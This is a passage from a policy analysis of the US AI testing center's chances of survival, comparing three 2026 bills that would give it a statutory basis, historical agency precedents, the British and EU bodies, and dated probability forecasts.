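The new majorities will matter more through their committees. Ted Cruz, who killed the 2024 bill to authorize the institute, will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Democrats will write the first drafts of the spending bills and can issue subpoenas. Ro Khanna has complained about missing findings on propaganda in Chinese models, and a committee with a Democratic majority could demand them. Subpoena power helped the EPA in 1983 only after a whistle-blower gave Congress something to investigate.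 Congress already has a place to start with the center, because former officials have told reporters that it answers informally to the White House.

Democrats used the Office of Technology Assessment's work against Reagan's missile defense plan, and some Republicans still held that against the office in 1995, when Congress defunded it. If Democrats use the center's unpublished test results to embarrass the president, he will have a reason to send future tests to an agency that keeps secrets better.

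The new Congress could also go further than the administration wants. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that tougher AI regulation would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. A bill that only gives the center a statutory basis would be much easier for Trump to sign, because his own administration designed the center's present mission. Some of the industry also wants Congress to act. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports on a request from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

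### Three proposals to give the center a statute

Three proposals from 2026 would write the center into law. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), sponsored by House Republican Jay Obernolte of California, is the narrowest and has advanced the furthest. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* comes from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell. Obernolte also wrote a much broader House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

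| | H.R. 9363 | Senate bill | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Center established by statute | Center established by statute | Center established by statute |
| Location | NIST, with an optional study of a move | NIST | Commerce Department, with no mention of NIST as its home |
| Funding | Authorizes $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | No sum in the section on the center | Authorizes $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
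| Main duties | Voluntary testing, classified and unclassified; foreign models; standards | Voluntary best practices, testing methods, content labeling | Testing, standards, content labeling, licensing private auditors |
| Reporting lines | Commerce secretary, through the head of NIST; may write directly to the National Security Council | Director of NIST | Commerce secretary; may write directly to the National Security Council |
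| End date | Five years after enactment | None in the section on the center | Three years after enactment |
| Progress by December 2026 | Committee approval in June | Introduced in February | Not introduced as a whole |

H.R. 9363 had five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after the House Science Committee approved it on June 25. The vote was unanimous, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule tied the bill to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would also change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI.

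The center's supporters have adapted the Senate bill to the new administration. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) says the new version reflects the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center. The bill would still restore the work on labeling AI-generated content that the department dropped in 2025.

The broad draft would have overridden many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Transformer reports that the override "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress. Its sponsors then tried to pass it in pieces. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, covers audits and transparency reports for leading developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan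 AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

None of the three proposals has become law. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The sponsors could also add the text to a larger bill that Congress is determined to pass. The 2020 AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend passed this way, as part of the annual defense bill.

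### Which threats the bills would stop

Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate the center from political influence and stop a hostile administration from getting rid of it. The precedents support the claim about survival much better than the claim about political influence.

Any of the three proposals would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the center just by announcing it. H.R. 9363 and the Senate bill would also keep it in NIST unless Congress agreed to move it, while the broad draft would let the secretary put it anywhere in the department.

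The end dates in both House texts weaken this protection. In Lewis's data, agencies that were temporary by design had 3.7 times the hazard of termination of others. Multiplying that by the ratio for a statute (0.48) gives about 1.8, so a temporary agency with a statute was at more risk than a permanent one without. That comparison overstates the risk here, because many of Lewis's temporary agencies had a single job to finish, and Congress often renews laws that expire. Under H.R. 9363, opponents could let the center's statute lapse without passing a repeal, although NIST could probably keep the center going as it does now.

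H.R. 9363 authorizes $20 million a year for the center but does not appropriate it, so Congress could still defund the center, as it did the Office of Technology Assessment. The broad draft would protect the center better by letting it charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend them "without further appropriation." Australia's Clean Energy Finance Corporation had comparable protection. But the fees would give developers a reason to want a smaller center, as the NRC's fees give power companies a reason to want a smaller NRC.

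**Loss of staff.** None of the clauses on the center sets a minimum number of employees. H.R. 9363 would let it hire up to 15 experts outside the usual rules, at up to the vice president's salary. This would help only if the administration wanted to hire them, as shown by the CDC's programs that have funding but no staff.

A court could probably enforce a few of the duties in H.R. 9363, such as the duty to define within 180 days which models the bill covers. The duty to "measure risks" is vaguer. Finding someone entitled to sue would also be hard, because the bill doesn't give anyone a right to a test, whereas mining law gave Harry Wiley a right to medical services.

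**Removal of the director.** Neither House text gives the director a fixed term or protection from dismissal, and the Senate bill doesn't create a separate director. H.R. 9363 requires relevant experience, which would make an obviously unqualified appointment harder but would not have protected Collin Burns, who was well qualified.

**Limits on publication.** H.R. 9363 says the director "may" publish an assessment, which leaves the choice to someone the commerce secretary appoints. Both House texts also forbid the center to publish information from a developer without the developer's consent. This rule could restrict reports on American models far more than reports on Chinese models, many of which the staff can download without asking anyone. The broad draft would at least require periodic, redacted summaries of auditors' findings.

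**Exclusion from decisions.** Both House texts require the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy. This would improve on an informal arrangement, which depends on who works in the White House. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff who pressed the Commerce Department to restore access to Anthropic's models in the summer, lost her job after the midterms. A legal right to attend would survive such changes, but it would not require anyone to consider the director's advice.

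The center would be best protected if companies depended on it. Under the broad draft, large developers would need an audit and their auditors would need a license from the center, so closing it would cause trouble for companies, as closing the NRC would. The House Science Committee, by contrast, advertises H.R. 9363 as preserving NIST's "nonregulatory role." That is probably why the bill passed unanimously and why it would leave the center easy to ignore.

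### Britain and the European Union

The British institute has a strong patron but no statutory basis. It has outlasted two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party, which is encouraging because research on British executive agencies suggests that new ministers like to end what earlier ones created. Its budget should be safe while Andy Burnham remains interested. Before the next election, due by August 2029, a budget cut is less likely than a merger with the AI Taskforce in the same office, or a gradual loss of staff to the work of spreading AI through public services. The institute's closeness to the prime minister also makes it more vulnerable when the prime minister changes.

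The European AI Office should last, because developers that sell in Europe can't avoid it and no single government can repeal its duties. As with the NRC, the dispute will be about how strict it is. Pressure from developers and member states would lead to long negotiations, few formal demands and amendments that ease the rules. A shortage of people who can examine a frontier model would also make the office less strict, even if no one intended it.

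### Where the precedents may mislead

The AI bodies are younger and smaller than most of the agencies in the earlier cases, so Lewis's ratios may not describe them well. Losing a few people could also do them more harm. The EPA could lose a hundred scientists and still write a standard, but a testing team could lose its ability to study biological weapons if three people left.

The center's staff might leave even without government pressure, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them far more. Most of the precedents involve layoffs or hostile managers, but a year without a director or interesting work could do similar damage at the center, and no court or appropriator could object to a resignation.

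The American and British bodies also depend on access that companies can withdraw. The Bureau of Standards could test Jess Ritchie's battery additive without his consent because anyone could buy it. Outsiders can use a released AI model too, but testing it before release, or with its safeguards removed, requires the developer's help. An AI testing body could therefore keep its budget, staff and statute and still be unable to do its job. None of the historical agencies shows how likely that is.

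Two other differences favor the AI bodies. The first is that governments treat AI as a matter of national security. The threat to missile research helped save Allen Astin's job in 1953, and the center's staff now have similarly valuable skills.

The second is that AI incidents can restore political support quickly, as Three Mile Island did for strict nuclear regulation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, but then "some scary thing happens" and there might be "a lot of interest in suddenly beefing up" the center.

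The summer of 2026 partly tested this idea. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing AI systems and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). McDaniel (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick path to a law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until AI safeguards passed (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

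The White House moved faster, and by early October it had announced a new group to direct AI policy, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Daws (2026) adds in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Its work would overlap with the center's, and opponents could then argue, as they did about the Office of Technology Assessment, that somebody else already does the job. So incidents revive support for overseeing AI, but that support may go to whichever body can act first.

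### Should a security agency take over the testing?

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State. One argument for a move is that the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which can conflict with warning about a profitable product. The Energy Department has secure facilities, national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Developers might also share more with an agency used to keeping secrets. The strongest argument is that presidents of both parties protect security agencies, so the testing would probably continue whatever happened to the center's name. On this view, the testing matters more than which organization does it, and attachment to NIST is sentimental.

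Publishing test results is part of an AI body's job. If only officials with clearances can read the results, a hospital can't use them to choose a model, outside researchers can't find mistakes in them, and voters can't tell whether the government ignored them. An intelligence agency may also want to keep some model flaws secret so that it can use them against other countries. And a body that never publishes has trouble gaining users who would defend it.

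The history of the Bureau of Standards partly supports each side. Its weapons research continued under the military, but its testing of commercial products, which no security agency wanted, eventually ended. Absorption into a security agency would probably preserve tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where secrecy often makes sense. But a security agency would be poorly suited to developing public testing methods, publishing comparisons that buyers can use, or reporting findings that embarrass an American company without threatening national security. H.R. 9363 offers a reasonable compromise by letting the center do classified tests while staying in NIST. Requiring the center to publish an unclassified summary would make the bill much better.

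A different answer is to put more of the testing outside government. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that *Slaughter* and an earlier ruling, *Loper Bright*, will erode neutral oversight by agencies. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Companies that opt in would fund it through fees. A president couldn't fire the auditors, but could still pressure the officials who accredit them.

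### Predictions to check

The chances below are judgments informed by the precedents, not calculations. For example, the center's 90% chance of survival implies about a 5% risk of closure in each of two years. That risk is only a little above the average in Lewis's data because, although the center has no statute, the government will be divided and the center will have useful allies.

| Date | Prediction | Chance | What the opposite result would suggest |
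|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Congress has still not given the center a statute | 65% | Support in both parties is stronger than the stalled bills of 2026 imply |
| End of 2027 | NIST has issued a final version of its draft on measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities (comments close on February 22) | 75% | Limits on publication have spread from test results to methods |
| End of 2027 | The center has published another assessment of a Chinese model, but no report critical of a leading American one | 65% | A critical American report would mean it has more independence than expected; no reports at all would mean it has less |
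| End of 2027 | The British institute is still separate and still has no statute | 85% | A merger would show that a patron is weak protection |
| When Congress passes the 2028 spending law | The center receives between $10 million and $30 million | 65% | Less would mean its allies do not defend its budget; more would mean that security concerns outweigh its legal weakness |
| August 2, 2028 | The European Commission has used its formal powers to demand documents or access from a leading developer, but has not taken a model off the market | 80% | No formal demand would mean that strong legal powers are going unused |
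| End of 2028 | The center survives under Lewis's definition, whatever its name | 90% | Low cost and friends in both parties protect an agency less than expected |
| End of 2028 | The center is still part of NIST | 75% | Absorption is a greater threat than neglect |

A major incident would change some of these numbers, especially those for funding and the statute. The broad draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an AI system did that much harm in the United States before the end of 2027, Congress would probably at least double the center's budget within a year. The events of 2026 suggest security agencies would still get most of the new money.
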